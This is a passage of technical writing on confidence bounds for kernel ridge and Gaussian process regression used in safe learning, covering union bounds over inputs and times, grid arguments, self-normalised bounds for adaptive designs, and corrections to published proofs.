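The bounds on the noise term so far hold with probability 1 − δ at one input that the learner fixed before seeing the data. In a safety check, the learner compares many inputs and then acts on the one that looks best, so it needs a bound that holds at all of them at once.

Suppose a learner measures each of 100 inputs 100 times, and the inputs are so far apart that the kernel values between them are practically zero. Each prediction then depends on the noise in the measurements at its own input, so failures at different inputs are independent. If each bound fails with probability 0.05, all 100 hold with a probability of only 0.6%.

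Suppose f is zero everywhere, the noise is always +1 or −1, and B = 5, ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The pointwise width is then 0.277 at each of the 100 inputs, nearly all of it from Hoeffding's inequality. That inequality is conservative, so the error at a given input exceeds the width in only 0.66% of data sets. A uniform bound at δ = 0.05 may fail in at most 5% of data sets, but at least one of the 100 inputs violates the pointwise bound in 49%, and with 1,000 such inputs the figure is 99.9%. Corollary 1 of Reed and colleagues, which uses the largest pointwise width in a region, does not lower these failure rates because all the widths are equal.

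The proof of the corollary relies on a valid bound staying valid when the learner widens it. That is true at each input separately, but it doesn't limit the chance that the bound fails somewhere in the region.

### A finite list of inputs and times

If the learner has only finitely many candidate inputs, the union bound (Boole's inequality) is enough to make the confidence bound hold at all of them. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. With Z inputs, the learner therefore allows each a failure probability of δ/Z, which increases L = ln(2/δ) to L + ln Z.

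The same argument covers repeated fits. If the number of fits T is known in advance, the learner also divides δ by T. If the number of fits has no limit, the shares must shrink so that they still add up to δ. Teutsch and colleagues give the t-th fit the share δ/(1.645t²), which works because the sum of 1/t² over all t is 1.645.

The table shows how much this widens the bound at δ = 0.001 for a prediction with 100 equal weights and noise whose standard deviation is a fifth of its limit m (s = 0.2). All widths are in units of m‖h‖₂.

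| The bound covers | Hoeffding | Bernstein, best λ | Chebyshev | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, one fit | 3.90 | 1.03 | 6.32 | 10 |
| 100 inputs, one fit | 4.94 | 1.40 | 63 | 10 |
| 1 million inputs, one fit | 6.54 | 2.02 | 6,300 | 10 |
| 1 million inputs, 1,000 fits | 7.53 | 2.45 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 1 million inputs, no limit on fits, at the 1,000th | 8.45 | 2.88 | 8 million | 10 |

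Hoeffding's factor grows with the square root of the logarithm L, so covering a million inputs raises it by only 68%, which the learner can make up for with 2.8 times as many measurements. Chebyshev's factor is 1/√δ, so the same million inputs multiply it by 1,000, and making up for that would take a million times as many measurements. Bernstein's bound lies in between because its allowance for large noise values grows in proportion to L. The increase in L also means that the exponential branch of the bound for chi-squared noise applies up to 171 equally weighted measurements instead of 60.

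The worst-case bound m‖h‖₁ needs no widening to hold at every input and time, because it doesn't rely on probability. When both bounds must hold at a million inputs at once, it is smaller than Hoeffding's for up to 42 equally weighted measurements, compared with 15 at a single input.

Allowing unlimited fits is especially bad for Chebyshev's inequality, because its factor then grows in proportion to t. At an input measured over and over, ‖h‖₂ shrinks only like 1/√t, so the bound gets wider with more data. A learner can avoid most of the factor's growth by refitting only when the number of measurements has doubled. If the j-th of these fits gets the share δ/(j(j + 1)), the factor at 1,024 measurements is 1/114 as large as with a fit after every measurement.

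### Between the grid points

A setting such as a voltage can take any value in a range, and no finite list contains them all. The proof of Theorem 3.2 in Teutsch and colleagues therefore lays a grid over the inputs, so fine that every input is within a distance ζ of a grid point. The smallest number of points that achieves this is the covering number Z. For a d-dimensional cube with edge length r,

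Z ≤ (1 + √d·r/(2ζ))ᵈ.

An interval of length 10 needs about 5,000 grid points when ζ = 0.001. The grid is used only in the proof, so the learner never computes anything on it.

The union bound covers the grid points. For an input x whose nearest grid point is x′, the noise term is

S(x) = S(x′) + Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′))εᵢ.

The proof must show that the extra sum is small, and also that the width at x′ is close to the width at x. Both follow if the weights change little between neighbouring inputs. Teutsch and colleagues assume that the kernel is Hölder continuous, meaning that moving one of its arguments by a distance ζ changes its value by at most Cζᵖ. Most common kernels satisfy this with p = 1, and for exp(−(x − x′)²) the constant C is 0.86. The paper then proves

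ρ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₂ ≤ ½·√(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)) ≤ √(Cζᵖ/2).

The paper bounds the extra sum differently from the change in width. Let G = (K + ρ²I)⁻¹, and let ε be the column of noise values. The extra sum equals εᵀG(k(x) − k(x′)), so it is at most Cζᵖ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Gε. Each entry is a sum of noise values weighted by a column of G, and a concentration inequality bounds it in terms of that column's Euclidean length.

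The proof bounds the length of every column of G by 1 on the grounds that the singular values of G are at most 1, which is wrong in general. The eigenvalues of K + ρ²I are at least ρ², so those of G are at most 1/ρ², the limit that Reed and colleagues give in their appendix. The bound of 1 is therefore guaranteed only for ρ ≥ 1. With ρ = 0.1 and two measurements at the same input, both columns of G have length 70.7. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the paper's inequality limits the sum of the absolute entries of G times the noise vector to 0.93, but this sum averages about 11 and exceeds the limit in 95% of cases.

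The May 2026 preprint contains this step. The slides Teutsch and colleagues used to present the paper at ICML list only the ingredients of the proof and do not correct the step.

The direct correction multiplies this part of the allowance by 1/ρ², and the learner compensates with a finer grid. Making the grid finer by a factor of 1/ρ² in each of d dimensions adds 2d·ln(1/ρ) to L, or 4.6 for ρ = 0.1 and d = 1. In the paper's simulations, the increase in L is smaller. With an interval of length 10, 1,000 measurements, m = ρ = 0.1, and a total allowance of 0.001 for the gaps between grid points, the formulas of Theorem 3.2 give about 185 million grid points and a Hoeffding factor of 9.13. The corrected formulas need a grid roughly four times as fine, which raises the factor to 9.27. For m = ρ = 0.01, the factor rises by about 4%. These increases are small because the allowance for the change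 in width shrinks only like √ζ, which already forces a very fine grid.

A better repair uses the inequality for ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₂ a second time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the extra sum is at most ‖ε‖₂·‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₂, and for bounded noise ‖ε‖₂ is at most m√n with certainty. For the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), the middle expression in the inequality is at most ζ/√2, which is far smaller than √(Cζ/2) on a fine grid. The total allowance becomes

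(F + √n)·(m/ρ)·ζ/√2,

where F is the Hoeffding factor. In the same setting, 141,000 grid points are now enough and F is 8.22. The bound is 10% narrower than the published one, and its proof holds for every ρ.

The calculation also shows that the widths in the paper's simulations with this kernel and bounded noise are valid. On a grid as fine as the published formulas require, the combined effect of the gaps is below 10⁻⁶, and the simulated widths include 0.001 to cover it. The general proof is still incomplete because of the mistake.

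### One inequality for all inputs

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, avoid the grid altogether. They apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the whole noise term:

|S(x)| ≤ ‖ε‖₂·‖h(x)‖₂.

Only ‖ε‖₂ is random, and it doesn't depend on x, so a single bound on it covers every input. For independent sub-Gaussian noise with variance proxy R² and inputs fixed in advance, their Proposition 2 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ at all x,

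|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B·σ(x) + R‖h(x)‖₂·√(n + 2√(n·ln(1/δ)) + 2·ln(1/δ)).

The result holds for any kernel, smooth or not, but the bound includes a factor that grows like √n. At δ = 0.001 this factor is 4.5 for one measurement, 12.9 for 100 and 34.4 for 1,000. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is exact only if the noise values are proportional to the weights. Noise unrelated to x typically has only about 1/√n of its length in the direction of the weights, and the bound does not take this into account. If the learner measures one input repeatedly, ‖h‖₂ shrinks like 1/√n, but the factor cancels this gain, so the noise part never falls below about R.

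When the learner knows only a noise limit m, the proposition is never worth using. The learner has to set R = m, and the proposition multiplies R‖h‖₂ by a factor of at least √n. Since ‖h‖₁ ≤ √n·‖h‖₂, the worst-case bound m‖h‖₁ is never larger, and it holds at every input and time with certainty.

If the learner knows only the variance of the noise, however, the Cauchy–Schwarz route gives a narrower bound than the grid. The expected value of ‖ε‖₂² is at most nτ², so by Markov's inequality ‖ε‖₂ is at most τ√(n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Covering all inputs this way multiplies Chebyshev's width by √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 measurements, while a grid of a million points multiplies it by 1,000.

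The learner can do better still by splitting the noise term differently. With G as above,

|S(x)| ≤ √(εᵀKGε)·σ(x)/ρ.

(Self-normalised bounds, which also allow adaptive designs, start from this split.) The average of εᵀKGε is at most τ²D, where D is the trace of KG. This number counts how many separate features of the function the data measure. It is about 1 if all measurements are at one input and about 100 if they are at 100 unrelated inputs. For 1,000 measurements spread evenly over an interval of length 10, with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) and ρ = 0.1, it is about 20. Markov's inequality now gives, for all x together,

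|S(x)| ≤ τ·√(D/δ)·σ(x)/ρ.

In densely measured regions, σ(x)/ρ is close to ‖h(x)‖₂, so the bound that holds at every input and time is about √20 ≈ 4.5 times as large as Chebyshev's bound at a single input. Far from the data, σ(x)/ρ is much larger than ‖h(x)‖₂, and the bound that holds everywhere is useless.

### Simulated sizes of the uncertainty region

Teutsch and colleagues compare uniform bounds by integrating the width η(x) over all inputs. They use noise with limit m = 0.01, 0.1 or 1 and standard deviation m/5, set ρ = m, B = 5 and δ = 0.001, and draw up to 1,000 inputs at random from [0, 10] in one, two or three dimensions. They run each setting 100 times. They compare against Fiedler and colleagues' Proposition 2, which they extend to all times by a union bound, and a self-normalised bound from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis.

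With few measurements, the bound of Fiedler and colleagues was sometimes the smallest, by up to 7.5% in average size. This is consistent with the published formulas, which give their bound the smaller factor up to about 13 measurements in one dimension and about 60 in three, where the grid is larger. Beyond that, the √n growth of their factor quickly makes their bound comparatively large. The simulations leave out the worst case, which, as shown above, is smaller than their bound in every run.

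The bound of Theorem 3.2 was smaller than Abbasi-Yadkori's for every noise level and dimension. The gap grew with the dimension and when the function could vary over shorter distances. It arises because the noise term in Abbasi-Yadkori's bound is proportional to σ(x), which is large wherever data are missing, while ‖h(x)‖₂ is close to zero there. With a linear kernel this difference disappears, and the two bounds performed comparably.

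Two details make the lead look larger than it would be in practice. The integral counts the full width even where it exceeds B, although the learner already knows that f(x) lies between −B and B. The paper's formula for Abbasi-Yadkori's bound also contains twice the log-determinant term that appears in the corresponding theorem of Fiedler and colleagues. For 1,000 measurements in one dimension with m = 0.1, the paper's formula gives a noise factor of about 17, and Fiedler's version gives about 12. Theorem 3.2's factor is 9.1, so it would still be smaller there, but by less.

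Bernstein's form was rarely smaller than Hoeffding's in these experiments. At a factor of 9.13 and s = 0.2, the paper's simplified Bernstein form is smaller only when there are at least 15 equal weights. With the better λ, four are enough.

Varying the allowance for gaps between grid points hardly changed the size of the region as long as the allowance was small. A finer grid only slightly widens any bound that depends on the logarithm of Z.

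A second experiment, with chi-squared noise, shows that this is no longer true for Chebyshev's inequality. It compares four bounds on a one-dimensional function with B = 1. The uniform Chebyshev bound and the truncation bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan both grew very large as data accumulated. Chebyshev's was smaller at first but grew faster. Teutsch and colleagues' own truncation bound stopped improving but stayed below both. Their sub-exponential bound was more than ten times smaller than their truncation bound, and more than a hundred times smaller than Chowdhury and Gopalan's.

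Refining the grid cannot help the Chebyshev bound in one dimension. The allowance for the change in width contains √Z·√ζ, and since Z is proportional to 1/ζ, this product does not change with ζ. In two or more dimensions it grows as the grid gets finer. The paper therefore chose ζ by numerical minimisation. The factor's growth with t also widened the bound.

Fiedler and colleagues tested how often their self-normalised uniform bound fails. They generated 50 functions, drew 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements for each, and checked the bound at 1,000 inputs. When the kernel was correct, the bound contained the function at every input checked in all 500,000 data sets, even at δ = 0.1, where the guarantee would have allowed 50,000 failures. Lowering δ to 0.0001 raised the multiple of σ(x) only from 6.95 to 8.19.

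### A pointwise bound among uniform ones

Reed and colleagues report much larger gains than Teutsch and colleagues. One of their tests uses a linear function with two inputs and two outputs, 100 measurements with uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and a δ of 0.05. The average width, summed over the two outputs, is 0.57 for their probabilistic bound, 5.72 for Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, and 7.53 for one that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017. The actual errors were 0.06 and 0.10.

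The comparison is between a pointwise bound and two uniform ones, so some of the gap comes from the stronger guarantee of the uniform bounds. How much is hard to tell, because the bounds also use different amounts of smoothing. Reed and colleagues set ρ = 0.02 for their own bound and ρ ≈ 1.01 for both uniform bounds. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires the larger value. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound allows any ρ, but the larger value gave its best result, and its width at ρ = 0.02 was 44.7.

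That last number comes largely from the formula. Reed et al. state Abbasi-Yadkori's bound with the term (n − 1)/ρ² (for a kernel of height 1), while Teutsch et al. and Fiedler et al. use the logarithm of a determinant. At n = 100 and ρ = 0.02, the term is 247,500, while the logarithm is at most 782. With the determinant form, small values of ρ would have loosened the bound far less.

The same table allows a fairer comparison with the deterministic bound of Reed and colleagues, which holds at every input with certainty. Its average width in this test is 0.86, less than a sixth of Abbasi-Yadkori's 5.72, although Abbasi-Yadkori's bound again uses the larger ρ. The deterministic bound also limits how much width is added by repairing the probabilistic bound. A learner that uses the smaller of the deterministic width and a properly uniform probabilistic width at each input has an average width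 between 0.57 and 0.86.

The advantage is smaller for harder problems. For a car model with five state variables, the average width is 5.60 for the probabilistic bound, 10.33 for the deterministic one and 14.0 for Abbasi-Yadkori's. So the paper's claim that its probabilistic bound is at least ten times smaller than earlier ones does not hold for this system with the standard kernel. With a kernel that contains a trained neural network, the widths are 0.46, 1.48 and 4.34, in the same order.

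## Does the bound survive when the learner chooses its own inputs?

The bounds on the noise term assume a fixed design, meaning that the learner chose its measurement inputs without regard to the noise. A controller-tuning algorithm instead runs the plant at one setting and uses the result to pick the next. Proofs that rely on fixed weights don't apply to such an adaptive design, and some of the bounds themselves fail.

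### Why the weights stop being constants

Hoeffding's argument and similar ones replace the average of exp(λS) with a product of n separate averages. This step requires constant weights. But the weights h(x) depend on every measured input, so if the learner uses the i-th reading to choose later inputs, the weight of εᵢ depends on εᵢ itself.

Two measurements are enough to show the effect. Let f be zero, ρ = 1 and k(x, x) = 1, and let the noise be +1 or −1 with equal chance. The learner measures x once. If the reading is positive, it measures x again, and otherwise it measures a distant, unrelated input. In the first case both weights at x are 1/3, so the noise term averages 1/3. In the second case the single weight is 1/2, so the noise term is −1/2. Overall, the noise term averages −1/12, although every noise value has mean zero, because the learner measures x again only after a high reading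 and so never corrects a low one.

When the learner chooses its own inputs, a pointwise bound can fail even at an input x that the user fixed in advance. Suppose f(x) = 0, the noise is normal with standard deviation R, ρ is negligibly small and the learner can take 1,000 measurements. It measures x until the average of its N measurements is further from zero than 2.72·R/√N, the sub-Gaussian width at δ = 0.05, and then takes the rest elsewhere. The bound at x is then wrong in about 13% of data sets, compared with 0.7% if the number of measurements at x were fixed. With no limit on the number of measurements, the average would eventually exceed this width with probability 1, by the law of the iterated logarithm, and the bound at x would be wrong when the learner left.

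The only random quantity here is when the learner stops measuring x, so a union bound over the possible values of N makes the confidence bound valid again, just as a union bound over times does. With 1,000 possible values, L grows by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 and the factor increases from 2.72 to 4.60.

### Counting the possible designs

If the kernel relates the inputs, the prediction at x uses the measurements at all of them. A union bound over N is then not enough, because the random quantity is the full list of counts (n₁, …, n_Z), the number of measurements at each of the Z possible inputs.

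Imagine that chance has drawn a list of noise values for every input beforehand, and that the j-th measurement at an input receives the j-th value on its list. The learner's rule then only decides how far to read each list. For any one set of counts, the weights are constants and the noise values are independent, so every fixed-weight bound holds. There are at most (n + 1)^Z sets of counts with up to n measurements, and a union over all of them adds

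Z·ln(n + 1)

to L. The resulting bound holds for every rule of choosing inputs and for every fit up to the n-th. It also works for sub-exponential noise, because the argument does not care which inequality it repairs.

With five settings, 1,000 measurements and δ = 0.001, L rises from 7.6 to 42 and the Hoeffding factor from 3.90 to 9.2. With 100 settings the factor is 37. For bounded noise, this makes the bound looser than the worst-case bound m‖h‖₁, which holds for any design and is at most √1,000 ≈ 32 times m‖h‖₂.

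Z acts like a dimension, because the learner must estimate one function value for each of the Z inputs. The count is wasteful when neighbouring inputs have similar function values, since many sets of counts then lead to almost the same fit. For a continuous range of inputs, Z is infinite.

### Self-normalised bounds

The standard solution starts from the inequality |S(x)| ≤ √(εᵀKGε)·σ(x)/ρ, which already gave the uniform bound for noise of known variance. This leaves only εᵀKGε to bound, and it does not involve x. The matrices K and G = (K + ρ²I)⁻¹ still depend on the noise through the inputs, but the following argument allows for this dependence. *Self-normalised Bennett inequalities for Hilbert-valued martingales* (Janz, 2026) gives a general version of the argument.

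Take any fixed function θ and form the product

Pₙ(θ) = Πᵢ exp( θ(xᵢ)εᵢ − R²θ(xᵢ)²/2 ).

The learner picks xᵢ before the noise εᵢ occurs, so θ(xᵢ) is already known. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy R², each new factor has a mean of at most 1 given everything before εᵢ. The mean of the product therefore never increases, however the learner chooses its inputs.

The θ that would give the best bound depends on the noise, so the learner can't use it. It can instead average Pₙ(θ) over random functions θ, drawn from a Gaussian process with covariance k/(R²ρ²). The average has a closed form,

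exp( εᵀKGε/(2R²) ) / √det(I + K/ρ²),

and it inherits the property of never increasing on average. Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality to such processes: a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and never increases on average exceeds 1/δ at any time with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, for all n at once,

εᵀKGε ≤ R²·(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/ρ²)).

The left-hand side is the squared length of the noise sum Σᵢ εᵢk(·, xᵢ), measured on a scale set by the learner's inputs. Statisticians call the bound self-normalised because this scale comes from the same random process as the sum, as in the t-statistic. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration*, trace the bound to 2004 work by Victor de la Peña and colleagues, well before the bandit papers that made it famous. They also give a different proof with the same constants.

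The determinant measures how much the data reveal. When the learner measures xᵢ, ln det(I + K/ρ²) grows by ln(1 + σ²/ρ²), where σ² is the posterior variance at xᵢ just before the measurement. A measurement at a well-explored input adds almost nothing. The largest value that n inputs can produce is the information gain γₙ. (Many papers put a factor ½ in front, which makes it the mutual information between the measurements and the function in the Gaussian process model.)

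The two kinds of design now lead to widths of the same form. For a fixed design and one input, the bound from the error split implies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (B + (R/ρ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)))·σ(x),

because σ̃(x) and ρ‖h(x)‖₂ are both at most σ(x). For an adaptive design, and for all inputs and times together,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (B + (R/ρ)·√(2 ln(1/δ) + γₙ))·σ(x).

A learner can sharpen the second width by using its own determinant instead of γₙ and by keeping B·σ̃(x) as the exploration term, because that term holds for any design.

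For 99 measurements at one input with ρ = 1, the determinant term is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. At δ = 0.05 and R = 1, the noise part of the bound is 0.33, compared with 0.27 for the fixed design. Letting the learner choose its inputs widens the bound much more when the data cover many unrelated inputs. With 100 such inputs, ten measurements at each and ρ = 1, the determinant term is 100·ln 11 ≈ 240. At δ = 0.001, the factor in front of σ(x)/ρ is 16, less than half of the 37 obtained by counting designs.

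γₙ grows like d·ln n for a linear kernel in d dimensions and roughly like n^(d/(2ν+d)) for a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν. In the Matérn case, the adaptive width therefore grows as a power of n, while the fixed-design width does not grow.

### Is the extra term necessary?

Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) asked in *Open Problem* whether the √γₙ in the adaptive width is necessary or an artefact of the proof. They expected that a term of order d·ln n could replace it, which is about the size of the term needed to cover all inputs under a fixed design.

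The answer affects the guarantees for algorithms that search for the best input. The GP-UCB algorithm always measures where the upper end of the confidence interval is highest, and its total regret after N rounds is at most about the width factor times √(Nγ_N). With the adaptive width, this bound becomes γ_N·√N. For Matérn kernels with ν below d/2, the bound grows faster than N, so it guarantees nothing. More complicated algorithms achieve √(Nγ_N), and Vakili and colleagues suspected that the width was the main reason GP-UCB's guarantee was weaker.

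Tor Lattimore partly answered this question in 2023 by proving that the extra term is unavoidable in a continuous-time version of the problem. His proof is for a direction that corresponds to no actual input, on a domain that grows with n. The original question stayed open until November 2026, when Hu and Simchi-Levi constructed a case in which the √γₙ is necessary, in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*.

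Each input in their construction is a pair (a, b), with a between −1 and 1 and b an angle. The kernel is the sum of a linear part and a periodic part,

k((a, b), (a′, b′)) = aa′ + Σₗ αₗ·cos(l(b − b′)), with αₗ proportional to l^(−2s),

where s > 1/2 sets the smoothness. The true function is f(a, b) = −Ba, whose norm is B, and the noise is normal with standard deviation R. The learner fixes the angles in advance: it goes through n/20 equally spaced angles in the same order twenty times. Only the offsets a depend on the data. Each one is a small weighted sum of the earlier noise values, which the rule can recover from the readings because it is tailored to this f.

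This would do little harm if the kernel had only its linear part. The offset aᵢ depends only on earlier noise, so the products aᵢεᵢ in the slope estimate would average to zero. The periodic part connects measurements at the same or neighbouring angles, so the slope estimate also contains products aᵢεⱼ with j earlier than i. These do not average to zero because the rule computed aᵢ from εⱼ, and it chooses the offsets so that these products push the slope estimate in one direction.

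At the input (1, 0), fixed before any data arrive, the posterior variance stays between 2/21 and 3 while the error keeps growing. For large enough n, with probability at least 6/11,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≥ c·(B + (R/ρ)·√γₙ)·σ(x),

where c depends only on s, and γₙ grows like (n/ρ²)^(1/(2s)). Together with the existing upper bound, this settles the order of the smallest valid width for this kernel as B + (R/ρ)·√(γₙ + ln(1/δ)). A width computed from the data doesn't escape the result. Any interval centred on μ(x) that covers f(x) with probability 1 − δ must be this wide with probability at least 6/11 − δ.

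The fixed-weight sub-Gaussian bound can therefore fail even at a single input. Its width, B·σ̃(x) + R√(2L)·‖h(x)‖₂, is at most (B + (R/ρ)√(2L))·σ(x). The factor multiplying σ(x) does not grow with n, so for large n the error exceeds the width with probability at least 6/11.

The proof's constants are tiny, however. With B = R = ρ = s = 1 and δ = 0.05, they guarantee this failure only after about 3 × 10¹⁴ measurements. The failure may start far earlier, but the theorem does not show when. It would also eventually be easy to notice. The error grows without bound while f stays within the range set by B, so the whole interval ends up outside the possible values.

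The construction needs the kernel's linear part, and nobody knows whether a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone shows the same inflation. The result concerns intervals around the kernel ridge prediction, and a different estimate might allow narrower ones. The result also doesn't rule out that GP-UCB performs better than its guarantee, since the inputs it chooses may cause far less inflation than the worst design.

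### What the fixed-weight papers cover

The strongest bounds in the earlier comparisons are for fixed designs. Reed and colleagues say in a remark that their probabilistic result is for offline data. Teutsch and colleagues say in a footnote that they treat the inputs as deterministic. Their main theorem covers all times as well as all inputs, and they recommend this for safe Bayesian optimisation, where the learner uses earlier readings to pick each new input. But a union over times only protects a learner that refits on a growing list of inputs chosen in advance, so it does not cover a learner that chooses inputs from its readings.

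Their simulations compared their bound with Abbasi-Yadkori's on randomly drawn inputs, so both bounds were valid and the narrower one was the better choice. In a tuning run, where the learner chooses its own inputs, only Abbasi-Yadkori's bound has a proof, and it is wider partly because it covers this case.

Several of the bounds hold unchanged for adaptive designs. The exploration term, the worst case m‖h‖₁ and the optimal intervals of Scharnhorst and colleagues hold for every set of noise values. The bound by Fiedler and colleagues that uses only the length ‖ε‖₂ of the noise vector also holds for adaptive designs, because the learner's choices do not affect the distribution of that length, but the bound's factor still grows like √n.

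A learner can choose its inputs one at a time and still have a fixed design. For example, the design is fixed if the learner always measures the candidate with the largest σ(x), because σ depends on the locations and not on the readings. The design becomes adaptive if the learner restricts the candidates to those that its readings have shown to be safe.

### Batches with a reset

A learner can keep the fixed-weight bounds if it works in batches, choosing all of a batch's inputs before taking any of its measurements and fitting only that batch's data. Given the earlier batches, the new inputs are constants and the new noise is independent of them, so every fixed-weight bound applies, including the sub-exponential one and Chebyshev's. Vakili and colleagues credit the observation to Zihan Li and Jonathan Scarlett, who pointed out that the fit must start afresh with each batch. Without the reset,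 the fit would include old noise values with weights that depend on those values.

Discarding data widens the bound. If the batches double in size, the latest complete batch holds between a quarter and a half of all measurements, so the noise part of the bound is between √2 and 2 times as wide as it would be with all the data. Using ten batches also adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to L.

In the earlier example of 1,000 measurements on an interval of length 10, with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the self-normalised factor is about 12. A union bound over ten batches and 100,000 candidate inputs gives a Hoeffding factor of 6.5, but the loss of data raises it to between 9 and 13. Batching therefore helps little for sub-Gaussian noise in one dimension with a smooth kernel. It helps more for rough kernels, whose information gain is larger, and for noise that self-normalised bounds handle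 badly. Batching also worsens the exploration term, because each fit uses fewer inputs.

### Separate data for choosing and for fitting

Data thinning splits every reading into two, one for choosing inputs and one for fitting. Hu and Simchi-Levi report that Shion Takeno and colleagues used it in 2026, for Gaussian noise, to reach near-optimal regret. In the usual construction the learner draws an artificial noise value W with the same variance R² as the real noise and forms

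y′ = y + cW and y″ = y − W/c.

The noise in y′ and the noise in y″ have covariance R² − R² = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so a learner that chooses its inputs from the y′ values alone can fit the y″ values as if the design were fixed. The noise in y″ has standard deviation R√(1 + 1/c²), so the noise part of the bound is 41% wider with c = 1 and 12% wider with c = 2. But with c = 2, the learner chooses its inputs from readings whose noise has more than twice the original standard deviation.

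Thinning needs normal noise of known variance. With other noise, the two parts can have zero covariance without being independent. A cruder variant works for every noise class, including sub-exponential noise. The learner measures each chosen input twice, uses one reading to choose later inputs and fits the model only to the other. This makes the bound 41% wider, as thinning with c = 1 does, because the fit uses only half the measurements.

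Both variants require that the fitted readings never influence which inputs the learner measures. This restriction matters in safe learning, because a learner that checks each new setting against the fitted interval and skips those that fail would violate it. The learner can use the fitted interval for such decisions only from one phase to the next, with a reset.

### Self-normalised bounds that use the variance

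The sub-Gaussian self-normalised bound has the same weakness as Hoeffding's inequality. For bounded noise, it uses the limit m and ignores the variance. Several groups have recently worked on Bernstein-type versions, which use the variance. Earlier Bernstein-type versions depended on the dimension of the feature space, which is infinite for most kernels.

Janz's version is the closest to the ordinary Bernstein bound. Translated to kernel regression with k(x, x) = 1, noise limit m and standard deviation τ, it gives for all inputs and times

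|S(x)| ≤ ( τ√(2Λ) + mΛ/(3ρ) )·σ(x)/ρ, where 2Λ = 2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/ρ²).

The allowance for large noise values contains 1/ρ, so it becomes very large when smoothing is light. The bound is smaller than the sub-Gaussian one only if ρ exceeds √(2Λ)/(6(1 − s)), with s = τ/m as before. In the example with 1,000 measurements and s = 0.2, ρ must be at least about 1.5. At that level, the Gaussian process model behind the fit assumes noise larger than the function itself.

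Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2025), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, avoid the factor 1/ρ. They follow εᵀKGε from one measurement to the next. A new noise value enters with the factor

gᵢ = σ²/(σ² + ρ²),

where σ² is again the posterior variance at xᵢ just before the measurement. This factor is at most 1, however small ρ is. For noise with standard deviation at most τ, the bound is

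|S(x)| ≤ ( bL + C√(2L) )·σ(x)/ρ, where C² is an upper limit on τ²·Σgᵢ known in advance.

The constant b limits large noise values through the condition E|ε|ᵏ ≤ ½·k!·bᵏ⁻²τ² for every k ≥ 2. Bounded noise satisfies this condition with b = m/3, and up to constants the condition is equivalent to the noise being sub-exponential.

The learner must fix the number of measurements n beforehand, and the guarantee then covers all fits up to the n-th. For C² the paper uses 2τ² times the log-determinant. Half of that is enough because gᵢ is at most ln(1 + σ²/ρ²), so C² = τ²γₙ works. The information gain now multiplies L instead of being added to it, which loosens the bound when both are large. For bounded noise, the paper also gives a version that doesn't need a fixed n but is looser by a logarithmic factor, and another that estimates the variance from the data.

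The other two recent bounds allow only bounded noise. Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025), in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits*, combine many one-dimensional Bernstein bounds, which leaves a factor of √73 in the result. Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025), in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, split the data into well-measured and poorly measured directions, and say that a longer proof would give much smaller constants.

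The table compares the published constants for the example, with s = 0.2 and δ = 0.001. Each number is the rounded factor in front of m·σ(x)/ρ. Since σ(x)/ρ depends on ρ, only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Bound | Noise it covers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori | Sub-Gaussian | 12 | 5.4 |
| Martinez-Taboada and colleagues | Bounded, sub-exponential | 11 | 5.6 |
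| Janz | Bounded | 240 | 2.1 |
| Metelli and colleagues | Bounded | 530 | 36 |
| Akhavan and colleagues | Bounded | Does not apply | 420 |

When the learner chooses its own inputs and smoothing is light, knowing that the noise's standard deviation is only a fifth of the noise limit barely narrows the bound. Under a fixed design, the same knowledge can make the bound almost four times narrower.

### Noise without a limit

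For sub-exponential noise in kernel regression, the bound of Martinez-Taboada and colleagues is the only one of these self-normalised bounds that applies directly. Centred chi-squared noise satisfies their condition with b = 2 and τ² = 2, which gives

|S(x)| ≤ ( 2√(γₙL) + 2L )·σ(x)/ρ.

The fixed-design formula for the same noise is 2√L·‖h‖₂ + 2L·‖h‖∞. The adaptive version has an extra factor of √γₙ in the first term, and its second term no longer shrinks when h consists of many small weights.

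Two other results cover sub-exponential noise only when the kernel has finitely many features. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) proves one theorem for many noise classes, but the width of its bound grows with the number of features. Chugg and Ramdas remove that explicit dependence, but their bound is infinite until the data cover every feature direction, and n measurements can't cover infinitely many directions.

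If the learner knows only the variance, the step-by-step argument still works. When a new measurement arrives, εᵀKGε grows by at most a term that averages zero plus gᵢεᵢ². Its average is therefore at most τ²γₙ, and Ville's inequality gives, for all inputs and all fits up to the n-th,

|S(x)| ≤ τ·√(γₙ/δ)·σ(x)/ρ.

In the example, γₙ is about 130. The corresponding fixed-design bound, which covers all inputs but only one fit, has about 20 in its place. Choosing inputs adaptively therefore widens the bound by a factor of about 2.6, much less than the factor of 32 from 1/√δ at δ = 0.001.

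## How does a bound become a safe decision?

The learner acts at an input x only if

μ(x) − η(x) ≥ the safety limit.

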